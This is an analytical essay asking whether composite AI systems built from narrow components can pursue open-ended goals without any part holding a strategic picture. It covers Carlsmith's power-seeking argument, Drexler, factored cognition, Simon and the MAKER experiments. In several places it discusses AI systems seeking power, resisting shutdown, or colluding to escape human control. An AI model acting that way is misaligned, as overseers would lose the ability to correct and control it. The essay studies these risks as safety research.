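# Can narrow AI components pursue an open-ended goal without anyone holding the strategic picture?

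## The claim that narrow parts can pursue an open-ended goal

An open-ended goal has no fixed list of steps and no fixed end. Making a company profitable and advancing a field of research are open-ended goals, but translating a letter is not, because the work stops at the last sentence. Developers now build AI systems for open-ended goals, often from several components, each of which is an AI system, program or person that does one subtask. These systems also need a coordinator to divide the goal, assign the subtasks, combine the results and revise the plan when a result is poor. The coordinator may be a written rule, a market, a person or another AI system. The components, coordinator, rules, stored records and people together form a composite system, and this whole system sells the goods or publishes the findings.

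For safety, it matters how much any part of such a system must understand about power. Much of the concern about advanced AI rests on the idea that a capable planner will work out why power is useful and then seek it. "Power" here means roughly whatever helps many different agents reach many different objectives, such as money, computing resources, influence or permission to operate.

### The argument and the reply

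Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set the concern out premise by premise. The part of his reasoning that bears on dividing up work runs roughly like this:

1. Competence at open-ended tasks in the real world benefits greatly from planning on the basis of a model of the world.
2. In business, politics or research, a model good enough for the job will cover money, influence, other people's reactions and the planner's own room to act.
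3. So a system competent at such tasks will tend to plan with a fairly accurate picture of what power would do for it.
4. A planner with an objective and that picture has a reason to gain power and keep it.

Carlsmith considers the first two steps likely, but he is cautious about them. He thinks usefulness is the strongest reason to expect strategically aware planners, because creating and selling products, running experiments and pursuing political aims all seem to reward an agent that understands what is going on and can spot the available routes to its objective. But he also thinks people have a poor record when they infer that a machine must have an ability because humans use it for the same task. Someone might have expected driving to take a good deal of big-picture understanding, yet the self-driving cars he had in mind had little of it. He would find it a substantial comfort if strategically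 aware planners turned out to have no special usefulness.

Thorstad (2026) disputes step 4 in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish what the argument needs. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means, including power. The objection relevant to a system builder is to steps 2 and 3 instead.

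The reply is that the work can be divided. A retailer's bookkeeper reconciles the accounts, a copywriter writes the product descriptions, a buyer compares suppliers on price, and none of them needs a theory of how the retailer might dominate its market or fend off a regulator. AI components could presumably do the same jobs without such a theory. The reply depends on the word "system" in step 3. Even if the goal requires a strategic model, meaning a representation of what would follow from gaining or losing money, computing power, influence or permission to operate, it does not follow that any one component has to contain it.

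This is the modest form of the reply. The ambitious form is that nothing has to contain a strategic model, not even the composite system. The two are easy to confuse, but the ambitious form would establish much more. The modest form establishes only that each part, taken alone, lacks a property that makes AI systems dangerous, which leaves open whether the parts in combination have it. The retailer example illustrates this gap, since a retailer normally has an owner who thinks about the market and the regulator.

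### Carlsmith's definitions

Carlsmith defines the property in dispute in two stages. The first is agentic planning, in which a system has objectives, uses some model of the world to plan how to reach them, and carries out the plans. The standard example is a person who plans a trip and then takes it, using a model of how actions lead to outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes score well by some set of criteria.

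The definition is deliberately broad. The planner need not contain an explicit objective function or maximise expected utility. It also need not have goals between assignments, so a program that plans only after someone gives it a task still qualifies. Carlsmith includes MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans its moves with it, but excludes thermostats and systems that merely produce plans. A language model that completes the sentence "The following is an excellent business plan" is not an agentic planner under this definition unless it produces the text in order to promote some objective.

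The second stage is strategic awareness. An agentic planner has it if the models it plans with are broad and well informed enough to represent, fairly accurately, the effects of gaining and keeping various kinds of power over people and its environment. Carlsmith says that, with these models, the planner should be able to match a person in answering questions such as what extra computing power would do for it and what would follow if it resisted being shut down. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith accepts that the property comes in degrees, and he requires only that a system behave closely enough to this description that the difference would not affect anyone's predictions.

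The planner must also use the model in generating its plans. A language model trained on enough text can write a competent essay on why firms hoard cash and why a machine with a goal might resist shutdown. If none of that knowledge affects its plans, it lacks strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. A builder therefore cannot establish that a component has strategic awareness just by asking it the two sample questions, because good answers would show that it has a strategic model but not whether it uses that model to plan.

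*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) uses "strategic awareness" in a different sense from Carlsmith's. It divides situational awareness, an AI system's grasp of what it is and what setting it is in, into five levels. Strategic awareness is the fourth, at which a system reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future existence, modification or deployment. This definition concerns the system itself, while Carlsmith's also covers power over markets, institutions and other people. A planner that understood what it could do with money and influence, but had no idea that anyone might retrain it, would partly meet Carlsmith's definition without getting any closer to the fourth level. From here on, the phrase has Carlsmith's meaning.

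Carlsmith's definitions are not restricted to single models. He explicitly leaves open that an agentic planner could consist of many interacting parts that do no agentic planning themselves, and he sketches a chief executive's planning job shared among several such parts. Ordinary language agents already show how agency can come from the way parts are combined. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a language model as not particularly agentic on its own, but as part of an agentic system when a user supplies an objective, the model drafts a plan, other software carries it out, and feedback from the environment changes the plan. The modest form of the reply is therefore at least consistent with Carlsmith's framework, but the ambitious form needs a separate defence.

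### Where the reply comes from

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that general AI capability could come from an expanding range of task-focused services instead of one general agent. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. The services include translation and image recognition, and also the development of new services, which makes the range open-ended. Providers of narrow services combine into providers of complex ones, and coordinating providers is also a service. Where other writers had imagined telling a superintelligent agent to cure cancer, Drexler divides biomedical research into jobs such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating resources and managing projects. He expects different systems to do these jobs while patients, physicians, regulators and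 legislatures keep their roles. He also expects AI systems to propose strategies and senior people to go on choosing among them, so humans can hold the strategic picture in his version. He does not claim that nobody holds it, or argue for a fully automated company.

The other source, factored cognition, starts from thinking rather than from products. Ought was a research organisation that worked on using machine learning for deliberation. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, asks whether people can solve difficult problems by composing small and mostly context-free contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". In the page's thought experiment, you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and has 15 minutes of its own time, but works so fast that you get its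 answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, the second layer has 10,000 workers and the third a million, yet nobody thinks about anything for longer than 15 minutes. The method matters to AI safety because of the researcher Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a machine-learning system to imitate people doing such small pieces of work and then applies it repeatedly to larger problems. Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition* primer gives another reason for wanting this, which is that people can supervise the steps of the reasoning as well as its final result if a program spells out how the task breaks down.

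Ought proposed factored cognition as a question to investigate and later ran experiments on it. The problems it studied were mostly questions with answers, where the work ends when the person who asked the top-level question gets an answer. Running a company has no such end point, so evidence for factored cognition would carry over only partly to open-ended goals.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

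Drexler and Ought both want narrow parts, but Drexler mostly means parts with bounded jobs, while Ought means parts with little context. "Narrow" could also mean that a part knows very little. Claims about narrow components often mix these meanings, even though each kind of narrowness has different safety benefits.

A narrow component lacks information about most of the world, so it has no strategic model to plan with. AlphaGo is a clear example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control, however good they are in their own domain. But the same paper raises the possibility that narrow systems, if they were agents trying to preserve themselves, might collude and pool complementary skills. Carlsmith also notes that a sophisticated system may infer strategically important facts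 from data that its designers thought harmless.

A task is narrow if it has a boundary, however much the component knows. Drexler's example is machine translation. A good translator, human or machine, needs to know about human motives, cultural references, sport and many technical subjects, which is partly why developers train translation systems on huge, unrestricted bodies of text. Yet the task is bounded, because the system takes in a string of text, outputs another, and the episode ends. Drexler also argues that if developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, training penalises any computation spent on something other than translating. He concludes that bounding a system's task does not require bounding its knowledge, and that even superintelligent-level knowledge need not by itself lead to strategic behaviour.

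This seems right for translation, and it is the best reason to think that a knowledgeable component can be a safe one. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like translation. He also warns, in a passage that people who quote the argument tend to leave out, that similar understanding applied to unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations "could engender enormous risks". Unconstrained profit maximisation is an open-ended goal, so his argument covers the copywriter and the bookkeeper but not whatever is in charge of making the company profitable.

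A component's brief is everything it is told about its subtask when it starts. A narrow brief limits what the component knows about the particular project, and is separate from how much general knowledge it has or what shape its job takes. A component that learned a great deal in training can still get a three-line brief. Ought's phrase about the big picture refers to this kind of narrowness. Drexler recommends it too, in his discussion of how to keep AI systems from colluding, where he calls it natural to give each system the information relevant to its own problem and leave out general circumstances. But a capable component can often use what it learned in training to infer what the brief omits. For example, a general language model asked to draft a letter requesting two more months to pay the rent can conclude that the tenant is short of cash without seeing a balance sheet.

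Of the three, narrow knowledge has become the hardest to obtain. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that current ways of teaching AI systems about the world, such as training them on large amounts of internet text, seem poorly suited to limiting their understanding of their strategic situation. He also suggested that the cheapest way to automate many tasks might be to train one general system and then adapt it to each task. This is broadly what has happened. Someone who sets up an "accountant", a "copywriter" and a "researcher" today is usually writing three sets of instructions for one general model, or for a few similar ones. All three roles could give sensible answers to both of Carlsmith's sample questions.

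In most present-day systems, then, the components do have a strategic model, though it can defensibly be claimed that they don't need one for their subtasks. Carlsmith's last condition raises the question of whether they use it anyway, which depends on their instructions, their tools and permissions, and how long they run.

### Two kinds of model a coordinator might hold

The coordinator is a harder case than the components because it cannot work from three lines of instruction about one subtask. It needs at least a project model, which represents the subtasks and their dependencies, budgets and deadlines. The reply to Carlsmith's argument is plausible to the extent that a project model is enough for the coordinator.

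A program can plainly coordinate some projects with only a model of the project and no strategic model. For example, a program that schedules the construction of a school holds a few hundred tasks with their costs, durations and order, such as foundations before walls and wiring before plaster. When the roofers are a week late, it moves the electricians, calculates that the crane hire will overrun, and books another week. A good scheduler may do this kind of coordination better than any human site manager. But it treats the building permit as one more task with a completion date. It cannot represent what the contractor would gain by befriending the planning committee or buying the only crane firm in the district. It also has no representation of itself, so it cannot consider what would happen if someone switched it off.

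The boundary is slightly blurred, because the scheduler can compute that doubling the budget would open the school sooner, which is a simple version of Carlsmith's question about computing power. But it cannot represent how anyone might get the extra money, how other people would respond, or what else the money could be used for. Carlsmith's definition requires models that are broad as well as accurate, so the scheduler falls well short. Still, someone could widen its model step by step, and it would be hard to say at which step the model became strategic.

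Building the school is also a bounded goal, because it ends when the school opens. Suppose the goal were to make the construction firm profitable. Every quarter, someone or something would have to decide which contracts to bid for, whether to borrow, and whether finishing fast is worth losing the council's goodwill. These are decisions about money, influence and permission to operate. Perhaps a coordinator can turn each one into a bounded subtask with its own narrow brief, while holding only a project model. Or perhaps choosing the subtasks well requires a strategic model. A builder therefore first needs to know whether the coordinator of an open-ended goal must hold a strategic model. Even if it need not, someone judging the finished system still needs to know whether a composite system can be strategically aware when none of its components is.

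## Splitting the goal: when parts can be done without the whole plan

How much a coordinator needs to know depends a good deal on how much the subtasks affect one another. If they barely do, the coordinator can hand them out and collect the results without understanding much about any of them. If each subtask changes how the others should be done, something has to keep track of those effects. A builder should therefore look at how the subtasks interact before deciding what kind of coordinator to use.

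### Near-decomposability

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave the standard account of systems that divide into almost independent parts. Its example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely between cubicles. After a few hours it has evened out within each room, but the rooms still differ. After several days it is almost the same throughout the building.

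Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable, because the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He concludes that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run. Once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how heat moves through the building.

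In a divided project, the thermometer corresponds to the few facts one subtask needs about the others. A retailer's bookkeeper needs to know how much the copywriter spent but doesn't need the drafts. If a few such totals are enough, the briefs can be short and the coordinator's model of the project can be small.

Simon also gives a way to check whether a system is nearly decomposable. He makes a grid with every cubicle listed along both sides, grouped by room, and fills in the rate of heat flow between each pair. If the system is nearly decomposable, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is zero or below some threshold. Fewer systems qualify as the threshold gets stricter. A builder can make the same grid for a project by listing the subtasks along both sides and estimating, for each pair, how much a change in one would alter the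 right way to do the other. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of the conceivable ones but common in nature and in organisations, where departmental boundaries act like the walls between rooms.

He had to loosen his definition to allow for consumption, which has strong links to nearly every industry, while most industries interact strongly with only a few others. A company's cash and reputation are probably similar, because almost every department draws on both. They are also among the things that a strategic model represents, so when someone fills in the grid for a company, the entries that fall outside the blocks may well be the ones about power.

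### The two watchmakers

Simon's better-known illustration concerns two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers call them constantly, and whenever either man puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as one long assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 short assemblies.

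Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% each time a watchmaker adds a part. Let E(n) be the number of steps he should expect to take before he finishes an assembly of n parts. He first has to reach n − 1 parts and then add one more, and there is a 1% chance that the telephone rings during this last step and he has to start again. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n), which gives

E(n) = (0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01.

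For Tempus, n is 1,000 and each watch takes about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, n is 10, each assembly takes about 10.6 steps, and all 111 assemblies take about 1,170 steps. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He multiplied three ratios: Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies, Tempus loses about 100 parts per interruption against Hora's five, and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. Hora does lose about five parts when the telephone interrupts him, but nine out of ten of his attempts run to the end and use all ten parts. Counting every attempt as five parts therefore roughly halves his estimated work and doubles the ratio. The correction does not affect Simon's point, and he did not ask anyone to take the number literally when he applied the parable to evolution.

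The advantage depends heavily on the interruption rate. If the telephone rang during one step in a thousand, Tempus would need about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120, so splitting the work would save only about a third of the steps. This suggests that the reliability argument for very small subtasks weakens as the components become more reliable.

The parable also starts with a product that divides into units that hold together by themselves, but a builder has to find out whether theirs does. Hora knew that a watch does, and designed his units with the whole watch in mind.

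### Doing each part well and the whole badly

A goal can divide into stable units, every unit can go as well as possible, and the result can still be poor. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, has an exact account of how this happens. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, describes a method in which a programmer breaks a problem into a hierarchy of subtasks. For each subtask the programmer specifies when it is over and how much reward each way of ending it brings. The program then learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, for each subtask. Dietterich distinguishes two standards that the combined policy might meet:

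- A **hierarchically optimal** policy collects the highest total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- A **recursively optimal** policy is one in which the policy for each subtask is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks beneath it.

A recursively optimal route can be longer than the hierarchically optimal one even in a simple case. Suppose a robot has to get from a room to a goal elsewhere in the building in as few steps as possible. The north door is 3 steps away, and the goal is 12 steps beyond it. The south door is 5 steps away, and the goal is 4 steps beyond it. The programmer defines two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal". The shortest way out of the room is through the north door, so the recursively optimal route takes 15 steps. The hierarchically optimal route goes through the south door and takes 9. The robot completes each subtask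 in the fewest possible steps, but its route is longer because the definition of "leave the room" treats the two doors as equally good places to end up.

Dietterich's own maze has the same form, and he repairs it by giving each door a value that reflects the rest of the journey. Here the values would be −12 for the north door and −4 for the south door. The program then compares 3 + 12 with 5 + 4 and takes the south door, still with no map of anything outside the room. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another repair for the same problem, in which the designer adds the relevant facts, such as the destination, to the subtask's inputs. That gives the component more to take into account, whereas the door values add only two numbers.

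But whoever computes the two numbers must know that the goal lies 12 steps beyond one door and 4 beyond the other, and so has the whole map, or at least a summary of the part that matters. Dietterich discusses an earlier method, by Dean and Lin, that starts with guesses and corrects them by repeatedly solving the full hierarchy. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it is not always faster than solving the original problem in one piece. He concludes that a program can learn good values in principle, but that in practice the programmer has to supply them. In his own experiments he mostly used a cruder rule, with a value of zero for ending the subtask in a desired state and a large penalty for ending it anywhere else.

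Dietterich nevertheless aims for recursive optimality, the weaker standard, because it lets a program solve each subtask without reference to its context. This would appeal to anyone who wants narrow components, since the same solution can then work in many places and leave out most details of the surroundings.

Business subtasks can often end in more than one way. A component negotiating with a supplier, for example, might get a low price but leave the supplier resentful, or accept a higher price and keep a supplier who will help out in a shortage. To choose well, it needs a number for the supplier's goodwill, which is an estimate of what that influence will be worth later. The component can use the number without understanding it, much as a department can respond to an internal price without knowing how head office set it. But whoever sets the number well is using part of a strategic model.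 This supports the modest form of the reply to Carlsmith, that no single component needs the strategic picture, but counts against the ambitious form, that the picture isn't needed anywhere in the system.

The number might instead come from records of thousands of earlier negotiations and how things went afterwards, and then nobody would need to understand why goodwill was valuable. That seems feasible for a routine purchase, but a company entering a new market has no such records. Open-ended goals tend to lead to situations that have not come up before.

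### A million moves without an error

Work on language models has split tasks nearly as far as they can be split. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, where one model wrote out the entire solution, strong reasoning models usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

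MAKER uses a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call receives the rules, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. For every move, the system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It also throws away any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because Meyerson and colleagues found that both faults tended to accompany confused reasoning. With gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, and k set to 3, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

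The mathematics of the voting is simple enough to derive. Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case because the wrong votes never split. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number n of wrong votes and n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Now swap every vote in it. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The second probability is always ((1 − p)/p)^k times the first, whatever n is. Every winning sequence pairs off with a losing one in this way, and the race is certain to end eventually, so the chance that the right answer wins is

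1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The whole run succeeds only if the right answer wins at every one of the 1,048,575 moves. If the moves are independent and p is 0.99, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that the wrong answer wins a move | Expected number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
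| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

Increasing the required lead by one vote makes errors 99 times rarer, so the lead needed for a reliable run grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. MAKER's success with k at 3 was more likely than the table suggests, because the model's error rate on responses of ordinary length was nearer one in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of three gives a perfect run about 99.9% of the time.

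The method depends on keeping the subtasks tiny. If each call produced m moves instead of one, two responses would count as the same vote only if all m moves matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the expected cost of the run would then rise roughly in proportion to p^−(m−1). With p at 0.99 and 1,000 moves per call, the expected cost would be about 23,000 times that of using one move per call. Tempus needs about the same number of attempts to finish one watch.

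For open-ended goals, the more important question is what the calls had to know. The prompt gave every call the complete strategy in two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the call moves that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, the call makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. From the starting position, these rules solve the puzzle for any even number of disks. The prompt also stated the overall goal of moving the stack to the third peg, but a call could ignore it because the rules determine every move.

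The plan for a million moves fit into two sentences, and the complete state of the project fit on one line. Meyerson and colleagues designed the task this way because they wanted to measure execution (following a plan) separately from insight (coming up with one). Their result is strong evidence that many narrow calls can carry out a plan very reliably, but it doesn't directly show whether such calls could have found the plan.

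They also make a safety argument that resembles Drexler's. If each step has a clearly limited purpose, the builder can restrict what the model sees and what it can affect, which should make the model easier to audit and contain. Running the steps independently should also make it harder for agents to collude. This is plainly true for the puzzle. For an open-ended goal, the argument would hold for the individual model calls, but it would not cover whoever or whatever writes the equivalent of the two rules and rewrites them when circumstances change.

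Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that MAKER assumes someone already knows the best boundaries between steps. They call this unrealistic for real workflows, where the boundaries are irregular and someone has to infer them. They add that a person does the splitting by hand and that the repeated sampling makes the system expensive and slow. The first criticism seems right, and Meyerson and colleagues had said that they took the definition of a step as given. But Kar and Kumar's own system also starts from a known division, because they test it on the Towers of Hanoi too and assign each move of the solution to a fixed place in a grid of agents.

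A smaller experiment in the MAKER paper comes closest to dividing a problem automatically. Some model calls propose ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on the pieces until they are simple enough to answer directly. The system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and, with enough votes, about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This shows that calls can do part of the coordinator's job without any one of them handling the whole calculation. But multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways of breaking it up, and Meyerson and colleagues leave the extension to more open-ended insight for future work.

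### When votes agree on the wrong answer

The voting formula assumes that errors are scattered at random. The Towers of Hanoi comes close to meeting this assumption. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for a ten-disk version with shuffled labels, and the failures fitted a pattern of small random errors that accumulate over the sequence.

Even there, a few moves caused trouble. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the two wrong answers competing with the right one, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistaken disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain, and that discarding long and badly formatted responses removed some of these double errors.

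Other tasks have many more such moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, split Checkers Jumping into one move per call. In this puzzle, two blocks of n pieces must swap places on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the MAKER experiment, the prompt contained the best strategy. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time once n reached 12, and the newer GPT-5.2 did the same at n = 15.

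Below p = 0.5, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. If a model gets a move right 40% of the time, a lead of three picks the right answer only about 23% of the time, and a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. With o4-mini, the one-move method failed beyond n = 11. The puzzle with 12 pieces a side takes only 168 moves, although the method had got through a million moves of another puzzle.

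Pushkin and Abbé fixed much of this problem by having the calls look further ahead. When the votes on a move disagree, their system asks the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it, then votes on the move those longer answers imply. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle up to n = 13. They also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so a mixture of models might do better than repeated votes from one model. Their comparison included MAKER's voting but not its filter for suspicious responses, and they say it is unclear how much the filter would help when a model is confidently wrong.

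*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory of networks in which agents check one another's claims. It counts MAKER as an example only in its structure, because MAKER's votes are repeated random samples, not definite checks. A vote measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right, so someone splitting up a real project also needs to know how they would check that it is right.

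### Signs that a goal splits badly

One sign that a subtask can't be done without the whole plan is that nobody can tell, when it ends, whether it succeeded. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about 500, because the burglar can finish one dial before starting the next. The safe has ten separate dials in both cases, so dividing a task into parts is not enough unless there is also a way to tell when each part is done correctly.

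Some business subtasks can be checked quickly. Sales figures can show within days whether an online advertisement works. But a decision to enter a new market may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then dozens of other decisions have also affected the result. In such cases a component can only judge whether its work looks reasonable, which is a weak test. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail at long tasks, describes agents committing to partial plans that seem plausible locally but harm the whole task. The harm comes through deadlocks, irreversible actions or accumulating inefficiencies, and agents have fewer ways to recover as the work proceeds.

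A subtask can also pass a clear test while the project makes no progress. Dietterich gives an example with two connected rooms. Suppose the left room's subtask ends when the robot leaves the room, and the programmer reasonably lets the right room's subtask end when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves. Unless it is already near the goal, the robot will move back and forth between the rooms forever, and every subtask along the way will count as complete. The programmer can easily fix this by requiring the robot to reach the goal before the right room's subtask ends, but Dietterich warns that such mistakes are harder to avoid in more complicated problems. A builder can look for them by writing down the test for each subtask before work starts, then trying to describe a project that passes every test and still fails.

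The other sign is that the results of one step determine what the next step should be. Everyone knew in advance that the 20-disk puzzle needed 1,048,575 moves and what kind of moves they were, but research does not usually work that way. Suppose a team divides up a drug trial, and the component that analyses the data must report whether the drug works better than a placebo. On average it does not, but it works very well in the few patients who had a particular infection. The component can complete its subtask by correctly reporting the average. Nobody had planned to ask about the infection, and that valuable question will be pursued only if something in the system has enough information about the trial's purpose to recognise why the exception matters.

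Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this difficulty. They say that to handle open-ended work, their framework would have to cope with an unknown number of steps, steps of different kinds, and answers that do not match exactly. They propose having the calls vote on the next subtask as one more step, as in the multiplication experiment. This could work where most sensible samples would choose the same next step, but it would work badly where the best next question is unusual, because voting favours whatever the model suggests most often. If one call in ten proposes the good question and the other nine propose the same obvious one, the formula gives the good question about one chance in 730 of winning when a lead of three votes is required.

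## Briefing the workers: people and models who see only a piece

After splitting a goal, a builder has to write a brief for each component, and the brief determines how much of the project the component can see. Factored cognition keeps briefs as short as possible, so experiments on it show what a brief can leave out and who has to make up for the omission.

### How a question becomes a tree

In the usual design, a worker receives one question and can answer it, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different worker, who sees only that sub-question, has perhaps 15 minutes, and may ask further sub-questions. Whoever asked then combines the answers or asks something else. A budget limits how many workers each question can occupy.

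Suppose a retailer wants to know whether it lost money on deliveries last year. The worker at the top asks how much customers paid for delivery and how much the couriers charged. The worker who gets the courier question is also given a reference to a folder of invoices, and asks another worker to add up a list of numbers. That worker doesn't know that the numbers are courier charges or that the retailer exists. If the answers come back as £40,000 and £46,000, the top worker reports a loss of £6,000. But if the retailer also made deliveries in its own van, the answer is wrong, and the workers lower down can't notice, because none of their questions mentioned a van.

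Workers can in principle carry out any computation this way, since they can follow the rules of a programming language one step at a time. When factored cognition fails on a problem, it is probably because nobody with 15 minutes could find the right way to split it. Splitting looks especially hard for problems like an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. Someone who reaches that exercise has usually spent weeks building up concepts, and a factored version would have to put all of them into notes that a stranger could use in a few minutes.

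Workers can also delegate the splitting. A worker can ask "How should we approach question 1?", receive a reference to a plan, and, without reading it, ask someone else to carry it out. The worker at the top then lacks even a project model. But the plan still exists in the composite system's records, and if question 1 is how to make a company profitable, it probably contains a good deal about money and influence.

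Christiano's recursive version puts the same person at every point in the tree. Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as a precise way to define a person's considered judgement, but admitted that it had many problems.

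Nobody could build HCH, but iterated distillation and amplification might approximate it. The model learns to imitate a person who has help from copies of the model's previous version, and each round of training adds a layer to the tree. With two sub-questions per worker, a hundred rounds would in theory approximate a tree of about 10^30 workers. Each worker is a copy of Hugh, so it knows whatever Hugh knows even though its brief is narrow.

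### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought tried a simpler arrangement with 103 volunteer programmers, using problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player worked on the problem for ten minutes. The next player took over the code and a shared document of notes for another ten minutes, and so on until someone got the right answer. One of these players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes.

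The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Fifteen problems had chains of five people or fewer, but one had a chain of 41. Those 41 players spent almost seven hours on their problem, and their code still had a mistake in one line at the end. To find it, a player would have had to understand the puzzle, the method and the program, and still have time to look for the bug.

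One player later described opening ten pages of notes on everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. A few times, reading them took the player's whole ten minutes. Progress was easiest when the notes listed a job someone could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, so some players spent their turns tidying the document and listing next steps. Writing a useful next step required understanding the problem well enough to choose it, so the planning was now done in the notes.

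The experiment had no comparison group, the players had little time to develop strategies, and most worked on only a few problems. The team concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. At least one researcher had predicted a poor result beforehand, because explaining a half-finished idea takes so long.

The relay's players could also see the whole problem and all the notes but lacked the time to use them, whereas a worker in a factored cognition tree sees only what someone has chosen to pass on. The relay's failures are therefore better evidence about handing over a messy project than about answering a small, well-chosen question.

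### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) tested an argument tree in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence shown. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

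The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 supporting true claims and 25 supporting false ones. The full data set had 2,722 judgments. When judges saw only the main claims, their median answer was a 50% chance that a claim was true. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. Its overall accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

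The team obtained this result by choosing, after it had seen the data, how to combine the judges' answers. It had to decide which judgment represented each step and how high that judgment had to be for the step to pass. Other reasonable choices gave quite different results for the same arguments:

| Judgment that represented each step | Score needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
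|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The method worked best when one judge's strong doubt was enough to reject an argument. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so this rule also rejected many sound arguments. Ought hoped that much deeper trees would eventually handle harder claims, but requiring every step to pass rejects more sound arguments as trees grow. A tree five levels deep, with three subclaims under each claim, has 121 steps. Even if judges wrongly rejected only one sound step in a hundred, independently of one another, a completely sound argument would pass about 30% of the time.

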